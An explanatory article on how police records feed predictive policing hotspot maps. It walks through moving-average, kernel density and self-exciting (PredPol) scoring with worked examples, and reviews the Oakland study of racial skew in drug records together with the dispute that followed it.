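# How police records shape predictive policing hotspot maps, and what police users ask about them

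## What is a hotspot map, and which records is it made from?

Predictive policing is the use of software to forecast crime so that police can act before it happens. Its most common product is a hotspot map, which police use to decide where to send patrols. A hotspot is a small area where police records show a concentration of crime, or where software predicts one. To make the map, the software divides a city into a grid of small square cells, ranks them by how much crime it predicts in each during the coming shift or week, and marks the highest-ranked.

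The predictions officers receive are fairly simple. PredPol, the best-known American system (its maker renamed it Geolitica in 2021), marked boxes of 500 by 500 feet, about 150 metres on a side. The research group Upturn describes its output as a map with the top 20 boxes in rank order. In Plainfield, New Jersey, a page of predictions listed a date, a squad letter, a type of crime and the locations, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). The company generated 80 predictions a day for the city, each for one of four squads working shifts of just under twelve hours. MuckRock's *PredPol manual offers a look into the world of policing pre-crime* reports that the company encouraged officers to "get in the box" and then rely on their own experience.

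Analysts can check the records behind an alert before passing it on. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), a study based on three years of field research in Germany and Switzerland, describes a Monday morning in a Swiss police station. An officer loads the weekend's home burglaries into PRECOBS, a burglary-forecasting program, and gets alerts for areas where it predicts further break-ins within 72 hours. He checks the data behind each alert and discards one because the burglary looks like the result of relationship troubles. For the others, he writes short memos, each with a colour-coded risk grid, and sends them to the people who plan patrols.

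### Forecasts of places and forecasts of people

Hotspot maps are a form of place-based prediction, which predicts where crime will occur. Person-based prediction produces names or scores for people who may commit a crime or fall victim to one. Chicago's police ran a well-known example, the Strategic Subject List, from 2012 to 2019. It scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to be involved in violence, as shooter or victim, and by 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the department's attention, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

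The two approaches need different data. Robinson and Koepke (2016) reported in *Stuck in a Pattern* that Chicago's list drew on people's past offences and the records of those arrested with them. PredPol's maker advertised in *PredPol* (2015) that its predictions used "only what, when, and where". A marked cell on the map does not identify a suspect, but everyone who lives in it or walks through it encounters the extra patrols.

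The distinction between predictions based on places and those based on people is getting harder to draw. In August 2025 ministers announced an interactive crime map for England and Wales, due by 2030. The UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* lists both the locations of past incidents and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders" among the map's likely inputs. According to UKRI's *£50m research and innovation programme launched to make Britain's streets safer*, the project's second phase aims to show concentrations of knife crime, theft, anti-social behaviour and other offences street by street.

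Crime maps are much older than predictive policing software. *From Crime Mapping to Crime Forecasting* (2019), a history by the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, starts with maps that Adriano Balbi and André Michel Guerry produced in 1829, comparing crime in France with levels of education. Lawrence Sherman and two colleagues later studied a year of calls to the Minneapolis police, 323,979 in all, and found that half came from 3% of all possible addresses and intersections. That result launched hotspot policing, in which a department concentrates officers on a few small places. In 2008 William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began work with federal officials on what they called predictive policing, and a year later the institute funded seven agencies to build forecasting models.

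### Why crime clusters

Forecasting crime by place only makes sense if crime follows a pattern. The usual argument that it does is routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson put forward in the 1970s. It holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to protect that target, all at the same place and time. Because people's daily routines repeat, these conditions should recur in much the same places. Crime records fit this theory. One Seattle study, which The Markup cites, found that half of all incidents reported over 14 years were on 4.5% of the city's blocks.

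Hotspots are stable over long periods and far less so over short ones, according to the National Institute of Justice. A department therefore hardly needs software every shift to find its long-standing busy blocks, but a forecast for tonight needs some short-term signal. The best-documented one is near-repeat victimisation, in which homes near a burgled one run a higher risk for a limited time. (When burglars return to the same home, it is called repeat victimisation.) Townsley, Homel and Chaseling first described the near-repeat effect in 2003, according to the explainer *Near repeat analysis*. In *Space-Time Patterns of Risk*, Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues (2007) looked for it in 10 areas across five countries, using epidemiologists' tests for contagion, and found it in all of them. Houses within 200 metres of a burgled home were at higher risk for at least two weeks.

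It is less clear why this happens. *Exploring Theories of Victimization Using a Mathematical Model of Burglary* (Pitcher and Johnson, 2011) sets out two explanations. Under the "boost" hypothesis, the first burglary raises the risk of another because the offender is foraging and comes back for more. Under the "flag" hypothesis, some homes are easier or richer targets all year round, and an analyst who pools them with safer homes will see burglaries cluster even if no burglary leads to another. A forecast should give extra weight to last week's records if the boost hypothesis is right, but several years of records would serve better if the flag hypothesis is right. Evaluations funded by the National Institute of Justice found that police departments are likely to overestimate how many near-repeat burglaries they have.

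### A burglary becomes a record

Suppose someone breaks into a house on a Friday evening while the owners are away. No record of the burglary exists when they come home on Sunday night and find the back door forced. They probably call the police. Egbert and Leese's interviewees said most burglary victims do, because insurers want a police report. The call makes the burglary a reported incident, meaning one that police record because a victim or witness told them about it.

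When nobody knows exactly when a burglary happened, police may record the time only as "weekend". One analyst complained that colleagues leave that entry unchanged even after investigators have narrowed down the time. Some victims also wait before they call the police. One officer said that when a burglary is reported five days late, the program counts it as new and raises an alert that police can no longer use.

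Police don't turn every report into a crime record, either. Inspectors in England and Wales check samples of reports to see whether officers recorded the crimes they should have, as the Office for Statistics Regulation explains. The share of those crimes that were recorded rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 94.8% in 2025, according to *How effectively do police record crime*, a review by the inspectorate, HMICFRS. But on average forces recorded 78% of crimes within 24 hours, and one force recorded only 2.6%, as BBC News' *More than 280,000 crimes unrecorded last year, watchdog finds* reported. A record that arrives a week late is almost useless for a forecast that depends on the few days after a burglary.

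Then an officer visits the house, fills in a form with the place, time, method of entry and stolen items, and gives the burglary a code. One analyst told Egbert and Leese that the department's system had about 50 codes related to home burglary. An officer who cannot remember the right one may enter plain grand larceny, and the analyst then has to work out from the free-text notes whether this was a break-in or something else, such as a brother smashing a piggy bank. The recorded method of entry can also be wrong, because officers know the code for levering a door or window by heart and often enter that one. These errors matter because near-repeat programs use the method to distinguish professional burglars, who may return, from one-off thieves. In the United States, a burglary can also go uncounted. Plainfield's police followed the FBI's Hierarchy Rule, which counts only the most serious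 offence in an incident, so they would record a break-in that ended in a killing as a murder.

Each address has to be converted to a point on the grid, and when cells are 500 feet wide, a small error can put the crime in the wrong one. The Markup's reporters found Plainfield reports with house numbers that did not exist, and others that gave only a street corner. Google's address-lookup service often placed reports hundreds or thousands of feet from where other services put them. *About data.police.uk*, from the official crime-data site for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, estimates that the accuracy of this step ranges from 60% to 97%, depending on the force.

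Records also change after they are entered. Police may reclassify a burglary as property damage three days later because of new evidence, or find that the report was false. The departments that Egbert and Leese studied keep a slower, more reliable database for investigations, but they fed their software from the faster administrative one because near-repeat alerts are only useful for a few days. Staff check the night's entries in the morning, and the program usually runs between ten and eleven. An analyst can then delete an alert, as the Swiss officer did, which is the last of many human decisions between the burglary and the marked cell on the map.

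### A drug sale becomes a record, or does not

On the same Friday, a man sells a gram of cocaine on a street corner. Buyer and seller both got what they wanted, so neither will phone the police. A resident might complain about dealing on the corner, but in most cases the sale will be recorded only if an officer comes across it. It is then a discovered incident, meaning one recorded because officers on patrol found it. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) separate discovered incidents from reported ones because patrols can discover incidents only where they are sent, while residents can report them from anywhere.

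With a drug sale, unlike the burglary, nearly all the loss of information happens at the start. If no patrol passes, the sale leaves no record. If one does, the officer has to notice the sale and decide that it is worth a stop. An officer who arrives a minute late may find only the buyer with the drugs, and will record possession with an exact time but with the location of the stop rather than the sale.

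An expert quoted by Robinson and Koepke says that statistics on drug offences, prostitution and illegal gambling reflect the "resources dedicated to" detecting them and don't measure how common they are. The first coronavirus lockdown in England and Wales was close to a natural test of this. As streets emptied, theft and robbery fell steeply, but recorded drug offences rose 22% in April 2020 and 44% in May compared with the same months of 2019, as Police Professional's *Proactive policing sees drug-related crimes rise during coronavirus lockdown* (2020) reported. Government statisticians attributed the rise to proactive police work. More recently, London's Metropolitan Police recorded 50,279 drug offences in the year to June 2025, 38% more than the year before. In Barnet Post's *Drug offences up by more than a third in London* (2025), Steve Rolles, an analyst at the Transform Drug Policy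 Foundation, warned that such figures can reflect changes in policing. The count alone can't show how much of the increase came from extra dealing and how much from extra searching.

Police choose which crimes the software forecasts, so even a recorded drug sale may not affect the map. Possession of marijuana and possession of harder drugs were two of the seven categories that made up over 80% of Plainfield's crime reports. Plainfield's forecasts covered car theft, burglary, gun crime, and a combined category of robbery and aggravated assault. Of 3,066 reports in the ten months that The Markup analysed, 336 were for those crimes. If a department did ask for drug forecasts, the map would largely show where its officers had already found drugs.

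### Calls, crime reports and arrests

Arguments about hotspot maps often confuse calls for service, crime reports and arrest records. A call for service is a request for police attention, and it may be about a road collision or a noisy neighbour. Police create a crime report once they accept that a crime took place. An arrest record describes the arrest of a suspect, which may happen weeks after the crime and in another part of town. Police forces in England and Wales typically hold these records in separate computer systems, and staff in some forces have to enter the same details twice.

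Maps "built on police data" can differ considerably depending on which records they use. Sherman's Minneapolis finding, the basis for hotspot policing, came from calls to the police. PRECOBS uses burglary records, most of which start with a victim's report. A map of calls would probably show the Friday burglary but not the cocaine. A map of arrests might show the cocaine, but it would include the burglary only if police caught the burglar.

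Crime reports are the most common input and the most mixed in origin, since a report can begin with a victim's call or a patrol's discovery. Often the file does not record which. Plainfield's reports, for example, did not indicate whether a patrol officer or a member of the public had raised the incident, so nobody could have separated the two kinds afterwards. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes the figures for England and Wales, says changes in how police record crime have made its recorded totals "better indicators of police activity than crime trends".

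PredPol's model used only records of reported and discovered incidents. Ensign and colleagues point out that it therefore predicts where someone will report or discover an incident, not where crime will happen.

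## How does software turn past records into predicted hotspots?

Hotspot software turns a list of recorded crimes, each with a type, place and time, into a score for every cell on the grid. It needs a rule for how much a crime from last month counts compared with one from yesterday, and for whether a crime across the road counts. The moving average, kernel density estimation and the self-exciting model each use a different rule.

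In an invented example, cell A had crimes 1, 5 and 10 days ago, and cell B had crimes 2 and 3 days ago. A has more crimes and the most recent one, but B's crimes happened closer together, so it isn't obvious which cell a patrol should visit tonight.

### The moving average

A moving average is the simplest forecast. The software counts the crimes recorded in a cell over a fixed recent period and divides by the number of days. Over the past 14 days, cell A averaged 0.21 crimes a day and cell B 0.14, so A ranks higher. Each morning a new day enters the average and the oldest drops out, so a burglary counts fully for two weeks and then not at all.

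The length of the period can change how cells rank, even when the records are the same. Over 7 days, cells A and B each had two crimes, so they tie. Over 3 days, B had two and A had one, so B ranks first.

Police do use methods this simple. In Los Angeles, crime analysts relied mainly on maps of crimes from the past seven days and placed their boxes on small clusters. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that researchers in Pittsburgh used a moving average to find long-standing hotspots and a neural network to find temporary flare-ups, and that the moving average alone captured more crime than several more complicated models.

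A moving average scores each cell using only the crimes recorded inside it, so a burglary one metre outside the cell's edge adds nothing to its score, even if it was close to homes inside.

### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation (KDE) removes the hard edge. It spreads each past crime over its surroundings and adds up the result. Statisticians developed it in the late 1950s to draw smooth curves through scattered data, as Levine explains in *Kernel Density Interpolation*, a chapter of the manual for the crime-mapping program CrimeStat. It works in three steps:

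1. The software places a small hill, called a kernel, over the location of each recorded crime. The hill is highest at the crime itself and slopes down equally in all directions.
2. For each cell, it measures the distance from the cell's centre to each crime and reads off the height of that crime's hill at that distance.
3. It adds up those heights, and the total is the cell's score.

The width of the hill is the bandwidth, the one setting an analyst always has to choose. Suppose the kernel is a cone, so a crime's weight falls in a straight line from 1 where it happened to 0 at the edge of the bandwidth. Cell C has two burglaries, each 50 metres from its centre. Cell D has none, but each of its four neighbours has one, 150 metres from D's centre.

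With a bandwidth of 200 metres, each burglary near C has a weight of 0.75 and each one near D a weight of 0.25, so C scores 1.5 and D scores 1.0. With a bandwidth of 400 metres, the weights are 0.875 and 0.625, so C scores 1.75 and D scores 2.5. D, which had no burglaries, now ranks above C, which had two. That may be sensible, since D is surrounded by burgled homes, but the ranking changed because someone chose a different bandwidth.

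An ordinary KDE map ignores dates within the period it covers. If an analyst loads three months of burglaries, one from yesterday counts the same as one from eleven weeks ago. Analysts usually address this by loading only the last few weeks and redrawing the map as time passes, but each burglary still counts fully until it suddenly drops out, as in a moving average.

### The self-exciting model

PredPol's method comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes further tremors nearby more likely for a while, and the added risk then fades. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, applied the same mathematics to crime in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, and published the formula. The predicted rate of crime in one cell at time t is:

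rate(t) = mu + sum of theta × omega × exp(−omega × (t − t_i))

The sum runs over every crime recorded in that cell before time t. The symbols have these meanings:

- **rate(t)** is the predicted number of crimes per day in the cell at time t. This is the cell's score.
- **mu** is the background rate, the crimes per day that the cell would have without any triggering. Each cell has its own mu, which stays constant over time.
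- **t_i** is the time of the i-th recorded crime, so t − t_i is the number of days since it happened.
- **theta** is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers.
- **omega** sets how quickly the effect fades. A larger omega means a faster fade.
- **exp** is the exponential function. Here it equals 1 at the moment of the crime and shrinks towards 0 as the days pass.

If both example cells have a background rate (mu) of 0.05, a theta of 0.5 and an omega of 0.1 per day, a new crime adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to its cell's rate. About half of that is left after a week, and about 5% after 30 days. In cell A, the crimes from 1, 5 and 10 days ago add 0.0452, 0.0303 and 0.0184. Adding the background rate gives A a total of about 0.144. In cell B, the crimes from 2 and 3 days ago add 0.0409 and 0.0370, and the total is about 0.128.

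In this version a crime raises the rate only in its own cell. Akpinar and colleagues describe an earlier version that spread the effect over the surrounding area on a bell curve, much as KDE does, but the field trials used a simpler calculation without the spread. As a result, when an address lookup puts a burglary in the wrong cell, that cell gets the entire increase.

#### Sorting crimes into background and triggered

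The software has to estimate mu, theta and omega from the records. The problem is circular, because estimating how many crimes a typical crime triggers requires knowing which crimes were triggered, and judging that requires the values of mu, theta and omega. Expectation-maximisation is a standard method for solving this. It starts from a guess at the values and improves it in rounds, each with two steps.

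The software first splits each recorded crime into shares according to what could have caused it. When the latest crime in cell A happened, the background contributed 0.05 to the cell's rate, the crime four days earlier contributed 0.0335 and the crime nine days earlier contributed 0.0203, for a total of 0.1038. The software therefore counts the latest crime as 48% background, 32% triggered by the crime four days earlier and 20% triggered by the crime nine days earlier.

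In the second step, the software takes those shares as given and recalculates the settings. A cell's new mu is the sum of its background shares divided by the number of days in the data. The new theta is the sum of all triggered shares divided by the number of crimes. The new omega is one divided by the average wait between a triggered crime and its trigger, with each wait weighted by its share. The software then repeats both steps with the new settings until the numbers stop changing.

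This procedure estimates how much each of the two explanations of repeat burglary from the previous section contributes. The background rate represents places that are risky all year (the flag hypothesis), and the triggered part represents offenders who come back (the boost hypothesis). But the procedure sorts crimes using only their times, so if three unrelated burglars hit the same block during a street festival, the model will treat their burglaries much like a series by one person.

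Missing records also distort the sorting. If police had never recorded the crime in cell A from five days ago, the latest crime would count as 71% background instead of 48%, because one of its two possible triggers would be missing. With enough gaps like this, the model will underestimate how often one crime leads to another.

The formula has no term for police activity. Mohler and colleagues note that a chain of triggered crimes may die out by itself or because officers interrupt it, and that the model does not account for such interruptions.

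### From scores to marked cells

In the trials, the police records system sent new crime reports to the company's servers every hour. At four each morning, the software re-estimated the model from the previous 365 days of records, scored every cell and put the top 20 on a map. Commanders printed it and handed it out at roll call.

The Southwest division of the Los Angeles police covers about 34 square kilometres, or about 1,500 cells of 150 by 150 metres. The twenty cells marked for each shift make up 1.3% of that area. Scores decrease gradually from the highest cell to the lowest, but the map shows only the top twenty, so it leaves out the twenty-first cell even if its score is almost the same as the twentieth's.

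Suppose cell A ranks twentieth and gets a box, while cell B ranks twenty-first and gets none. Their scores differ by 0.016 crimes a day, so if both rates held, A would have one more crime than B about every two months. The printout had a map of the boxes and a list of the nearest cross streets, so an officer could not tell from it how close B came to getting a box.

If the victim of yesterday's crime in cell A had never called the police, A's score would be about 0.099 instead of 0.144. B's score would still be 0.128, so the box would move to B even though A has more crime.

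Missing records also affect the score in a second way, because the software estimates mu from the same files. Suppose people around cell A have been reporting fewer crimes all year, and this has lowered its estimated mu by a third, to 0.033. Even with all three recent crimes on file, A now scores 0.127 and falls just behind B.

| Method and records | Cell A | Cell B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
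| Count over 3 days | 1 | 2 | B |
| Count over 7 days | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Count over 14 days | 3 | 2 | A |
| Self-exciting model, complete records | 0.144 | 0.128 | A |
| Self-exciting model, A's latest crime missing | 0.099 | 0.128 | B |
| Self-exciting model, A's background rate a third too low | 0.127 | 0.128 | B |

The example cells are unusually busy. Across Southwest, police recorded about eight of the targeted crimes a day, or roughly one per cell every six months. In a cell with so few crimes, a single record makes up a larger part of the score.

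In practice, the background rate probably affected the maps more than the latest crimes did. Mohler and colleagues found that in Southwest, on average 97% of the model's boxes were in the same place the next day, 75% after 15 days and 62% after 30 days. Only 27% of the boxes that human analysts placed stayed in the same place from one day to the next, because the analysts followed recent crimes. So a map that the software redraws every day can still mostly reflect last year's records. A neighbourhood that underreports crime all year can stay off the map for months, while a burglary that goes unrecorded this week may move one box.

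### Choosing the crimes and the period

People make several decisions before the software calculates anything, starting with which records to load. In Los Angeles, the trials covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which made up 55% of reported crime there. In Kent, they also covered criminal damage, robbery and violence, including sexual offences. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that victims underreport all of these crimes.

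Some departments use more than crime reports to predict hotspots. Spencer Chainey, a crime-mapping researcher then at University College London, told Grassegger in *Simple truth inside the black box* that hotspot analysis uses recorded crimes, calls for service and stop-and-search records. Stop-and-search records exist only where an officer decided to stop somebody. Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a model that also used juvenile arrests from the past six months and the number of residents on probation or parole in each cell.

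Chainey doubted that more data makes a better map. He said some companies load 50 to 100 variables, about half of which duplicate the others. If a model adds up two variables that reflect the same problem, it counts the problem twice and overestimates the risk. In his view, the best predictor is where crime has happened before.

The choice of crime type also changes the map. Shoplifting happens only where there are shops, and it is the most concentrated category in an early analysis of police data by Safer Streets, a British research project on hotspot mapping. When software pools several offences and counts each one equally, common offences have more influence on the map than rare ones, so a pooled map of thefts and stabbings would show mostly thefts.

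The next decision is the training window, the span of past records that the software learns from. Mohler and colleagues say they chose 365 days subjectively, in line with other studies that used one or two years. A foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia used three years of records and weighted the most recent year at 1, the year before at 0.5 and the oldest at 0.25.

The Kent trial included a small test of how much the time window matters. The researchers ranked cells by a count of recent crimes, once over 3 days and once over 7, and checked how many later crimes fell inside the top cells. In the Maidstone division, the 3-day map captured 18 of 615 crimes and the 7-day map captured 38. The gap was much smaller in the neighbouring Sevenoaks division, where the maps captured 17 and 20 of 576 crimes. Both maps used the same records and counting rule, so the differences came from the window alone.

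In a larger study, *The Concentration-Dynamics Tradeoff in Crime Hot Spotting*, Mohler, Short and Brantingham (2017) used seven years of Los Angeles records. They divided the city into cells of 200 by 200 metres and marked the cells with the most robberies until these accounted for a quarter of all robberies in a given period. They then counted how many of the same cells were hotspots again in the next period. The share was 2.9% from week to week, 11.9% from month to month and 47.2% from year to year.

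Short windows also made crime look far more concentrated. Over a week, a quarter of the robberies fell on about 0.1% of the city's land, compared with 1.1% over the full seven years. The three researchers call this a trade-off, because small, short-term hotspots pack more crime into less space but soon move.

Some of that concentration may be due to chance when crime counts are small. Safer Streets' *Measuring Crime Concentration (Part 1)* (2025) works through a case where every cell has the same risk. If 100 crimes fall at random on 1,000 cells, about 905 cells will have none, about 90 will have one, and four or five will have two. A ranking would put those four or five at the top, and an analyst might look for a cause even though their risk is no higher than that of any other cell.

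Safer Streets' *Measuring Crime Concentration (Part 2)* (2025) compared real records from West Yorkshire with random data of this kind, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 when everything is in one place. For violent crime, with about 11,000 incidents a month, most of the concentration was real. For possession of weapons, with about 210 a month, almost all of the apparent concentration came from the low numbers. Antisocial behaviour seemed to become more concentrated every winter only because there were fewer incidents. A monthly map of a rare crime can therefore largely reflect chance, even if every record behind it is correct.

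### Choosing the cell size and the bandwidth

The Los Angeles and Kent trials used 150-metre cells, the size of a city block in the Foothill division of Los Angeles. The researchers used that size everywhere, including rural Kent. They could have estimated the best size from the data, which generally gives smaller cells when there is more data, but officers find many small hotspots harder to patrol than a few large ones.

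Other researchers have used very different cell sizes. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) lists a study of gun violence in Little Rock, Arkansas, that used cells of 91 by 91 metres and a time unit of six months, and other studies that used cells of a square kilometre or more. The paper itself uses cells of about 0.2 square kilometres, chosen to show local patterns without leaving the data too sparse for a useful forecast.

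Larger cells produce steadier maps. In the Los Angeles records, yearly assault hotspots covered 1.1% of the city's land with 200-metre cells and 2.8% with 800-metre cells, and the share of hotspots that recurred the next year rose from 28.1% to 63.3%. *Need to go further*, a study of burglary, found a similar pattern when it tested whether burglaries within a cell came in waves or at random. Non-random waves appeared in 91.1% of 5-kilometre cells, 70.3% of 1-kilometre cells and 44.7% of 250-metre cells, even after leaving out cells with very few burglaries. The smallest cells are the most useful to a patrol, but in more than half of them the timing of past burglaries showed no pattern a forecast could use.

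*Identifying the appropriate spatial resolution for the analysis of crime patterns* describes a test on burglary and theft records from Vancouver. The researchers laid finer and finer grids over the city and checked at each step how closely two versions of the same crime pattern matched. The best cell size varied with the type of crime and the number of events.

By contrast, Hart and Zandbergen (2014), in *Kernel density estimation and hotspot mapping*, found that cell size had little or no effect on how well maps predicted crime, while bandwidth had some effect. These findings can be reconciled because cells have different roles in different methods. In KDE, the kernel does the smoothing, and the cells only determine where the software measures the height of the surface. Smaller cells sharpen the map's edges but don't move its peaks. In a moving average or the published self-exciting model,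 cells group crimes together, so moving a cell's edge by 50 metres may separate two burglaries that were previously counted together.

Bandwidth is the setting to worry about in KDE. Levine found no consensus on how to choose it and few guidelines beyond looking at the result, so CrimeStat leaves the choice to the user. A narrow bandwidth produces a map full of peaks and valleys, and with few records those peaks may be just random variation. A wide bandwidth produces a smoother map that can hide a real cluster on a single street.

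Researchers disagree about how much the shape of the kernel matters. In Levine's experience the differences between shapes are small, and UCGIS's *Kernels and Density Estimation*, a reference entry for geographers, also ranks bandwidth as the more important choice. But Hart and Zandbergen found that the interpolation method, which in CrimeStat means the kernel's shape, had a considerable effect on accuracy.

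Someone also has to choose a cut-off for KDE maps, the height the surface must reach before a place counts as hot. Milic, Popovic and colleagues, who studied this choice, point out that most research on KDE settings has neglected it and looked at cell size and bandwidth instead.

### Britain's Concentrations of Crime project

The interactive crime map planned for England and Wales will need the same decisions on a national scale. Concentrations of Crime, the research challenge developing the map, began with £4 million from the UK government, which asked for prototypes by April 2026. Researchers on the project have published some of their tests, in which they sort about 18 million incidents, from three years of open police data, into about 1.5 million hexagonal cells.

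The unit used to count incidents can change how concentrated they appear. In one test, researchers counted a month of antisocial behaviour in West Yorkshire, about 2,700 incidents, both by census areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents and by a similar number of squares 1,200 metres wide. The Gini coefficient was 0.61 for the census areas and 0.82 for the squares, but about 15% of the squares had no residents. When the researchers compared the counts with those expected from each unit's population, the coefficient for the squares fell to 0.13, because most of the apparent hotspots on the grid were simply places where people live.

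A department may still want to patrol crowded places with high crime counts, since that is where the victims are. But a map of plain counts can't show whether a street's count is high because the people there face more risk or because the street is crowded.

In their presentation slides *What are we measuring?*, Davies, Birks and Smith name three choices behind any hotspot map: the spatial unit, the lookback window (their term for the training window) and how often police update the map. They varied the first two using violence and sexual offences in West Yorkshire and found the same trade-off as in Los Angeles. Finer cells and shorter windows gave more concentrated hotspots that changed more from one period to the next. They argue that the right balance depends on what police plan to do. Patrols can follow a map that changes every month, so the researchers paired them with 6 months of data.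 Problem-oriented policing, in which officers try to fix the cause of trouble at a place, takes longer, so they paired it with 24 months.

They then simulated the last year of the data to estimate how much crime police might have prevented in the cells each method would have picked. For problem-oriented policing, they assumed a 35% cut in every treated cell, based on earlier research. With 420 cells across England and Wales, the estimated national reduction was about 14% for street crime, 6% for retail crime, and 2.5% for knife crime and antisocial behaviour. If the 35% assumption applies to all of these figures, the chosen cells held about 40% of the country's street crime but only about 7% of its antisocial behaviour. The estimates depend on that assumption, but the differences between crime types come from the records.

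The simulation also compared ways of allocating the 420 cells: ranking every cell in the country by its count, giving each police force the same number, or dividing them according to the size of each force's workforce or of its crime problem. The Home Office currently uses the last method. The national ranking and the Home Office method produced the largest estimated reductions, but Davies and colleagues warn of substantial consequences for forces' workloads and for fairness between areas. Under a national ranking, for example, the highest-ranked street in a quiet county might not appear on the map.

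## What does a map inherit from police records?

A hotspot map can be distorted on the first day officers use it. The software has not yet influenced any patrols, so any distortion comes from the records the department loaded into it. Those records depend partly on where officers spent their time in earlier years and on what their commanders told them to look for.

A change in police orders can greatly alter arrest records, as happened with marijuana arrests in New York. In the early 1990s the city's police adopted "quality-of-life" policing, which meant strict enforcement against minor offences. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, summarises research by Golub and colleagues, who found that arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. The arrests also shifted from the transit system and tourist areas near lower Manhattan to public housing projects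 in Brooklyn and Queens. Transit police made 499 of these arrests in 1995 and 57 in 2003, while housing police made none in 1994 and 3,769 in 2003. Marijuana smokers presumably had not moved around the city in the same way. Hotspot software using these arrests would probably have produced very different maps in 1995 and 2003.

### The Oakland study

The best-known test of whether software passes such a skew on to the map used drug records from the police in Oakland, California. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), statistician Kristian Lum and political scientist William Isaac ran the self-exciting model that PredPol's founders had published on these records and looked at which cells it marked. They did the work with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to study human rights violations.

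Nobody can tell from police records alone whether they are representative, so Isaac and Lum needed a second picture of drug crime that did not come from the police. They chose drugs because public health surveys ask about drug use, whereas an outside comparison is harder to find for burglary or violence. Whitcher, in *Quantifying Injustice*, explains how they built theirs:

1. They made a synthetic population of Oakland, which is a list of invented residents whose gender, age, race, household income and home location together match the 2010 census.
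2. From the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, they estimated the probability that a person with each profile had used illegal drugs in the past year.
3. They labelled each invented resident a user or a non-user at random, according to that probability, and then counted the users in each 150-metre cell.

On the resulting map, drug users lived all over the city. Their share of the population barely changed from place to place, so the cells with more users were mostly just the cells with more residents. The police records for 2010 looked very different. They clustered in West Oakland and in Fruitvale, around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These clusters had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. (International Boulevard also stood out on the survey-based map, but far less sharply.)

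Isaac and Lum then ran the model for every day of 2011. Each day it used the previous six months of police records, half the span used in PredPol's own trials, and marked the cells with the highest predicted rate of drug crime. In this main run they left the police data unaltered, which assumes that extra patrols would find no extra crime. The predictions therefore had no effect on the records, and any skew on the map was already in the data.

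The model marked almost the same areas that already had the most drug crime in police records. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents who were neither Black nor white at about 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all three groups and slightly higher among white residents, at just over 15%. The differences between racial groups are much smaller than the 200-fold difference between places because people of every group live both inside and outside the marked areas.

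The cut-off on a hotspot map can magnify a difference in recording. Suppose cells E and F each have 50 drug offences a year, but police patrol E often and record ten offences there, compared with two in F. If a cell needs about five recorded offences to make the map, E gets patrols every day and F gets none. Isaac makes a related point about Oakland, where the model marked too few cells for its map to reflect how widely drug use was spread.

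Isaac and Lum also ran a version that assumed a 20% chance each day that patrols would discover additional crimes in a marked cell. The model's confidence that the marked cells held most of the city's drug crime then kept increasing. Ensign and colleagues later used the same Oakland data to study this feedback loop with an urn model. The main finding does not depend on the loop, since the twofold difference appears even when patrols discover no additional crimes.

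In Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum says that the algorithm did what the researchers asked by learning the patterns in the data. Whitcher quotes the study's summary of predictive policing: "it is predicting future policing, not future crime."

The survey-based map has weaknesses too. It assumes that people in Oakland use drugs at the same rate as similar people across the country, and that people answer health surveys truthfully. Isaac and Lum reasoned that people have less incentive to lie to health workers than to the police. The map's most doubtful step is placing every drug crime at the user's home. Lum defends this in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, arguing that about 65% of the incidents in the police data were for possession and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors.

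That is a fair argument about where people use drugs, but a weaker one about where police could find them. If an officer stops a buyer beside a street market, the possession offence is at the market, wherever the buyer lives. The survey also counts someone who smoked marijuana once in the year the same as a daily heroin user, and it doesn't show where dealers stand. Street dealing may therefore explain part of the 200-fold gap, but the study can't show how much.

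### The dispute over drug records

PredPol objected that Isaac and Lum had tested something the company did not sell. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company leaves out drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". He thus accepted the study's premise about drug records and denied only that it applied to PredPol.

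MacDonald also said that the software uses crime reports, not arrests. In Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), he gave the example of a city where most car thefts happen in Black neighbourhoods. He argued that the records would show where the victims were, not who stole the cars, and that people whose cars have been stolen will want more patrols.

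Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor and himself a critic of predictive policing, made much the same objection in The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race*. He called the Oakland model hypothetical because PredPol used neither drug crimes nor arrests and Oakland did not use PredPol. He thought Chicago's list of people was a more urgent problem because it did use arrests.

The objection about arrests is mistaken, because the Oakland data were crime reports and included incidents that led to no arrest or citation. Lum explains that she and Isaac simplified their language for a general magazine, which may have started the confusion. But the correction helps their case less than it might seem, because most drug crime reports also begin with an officer finding something. For a map, they are therefore more like drug arrests than like victims' reports of burglary.

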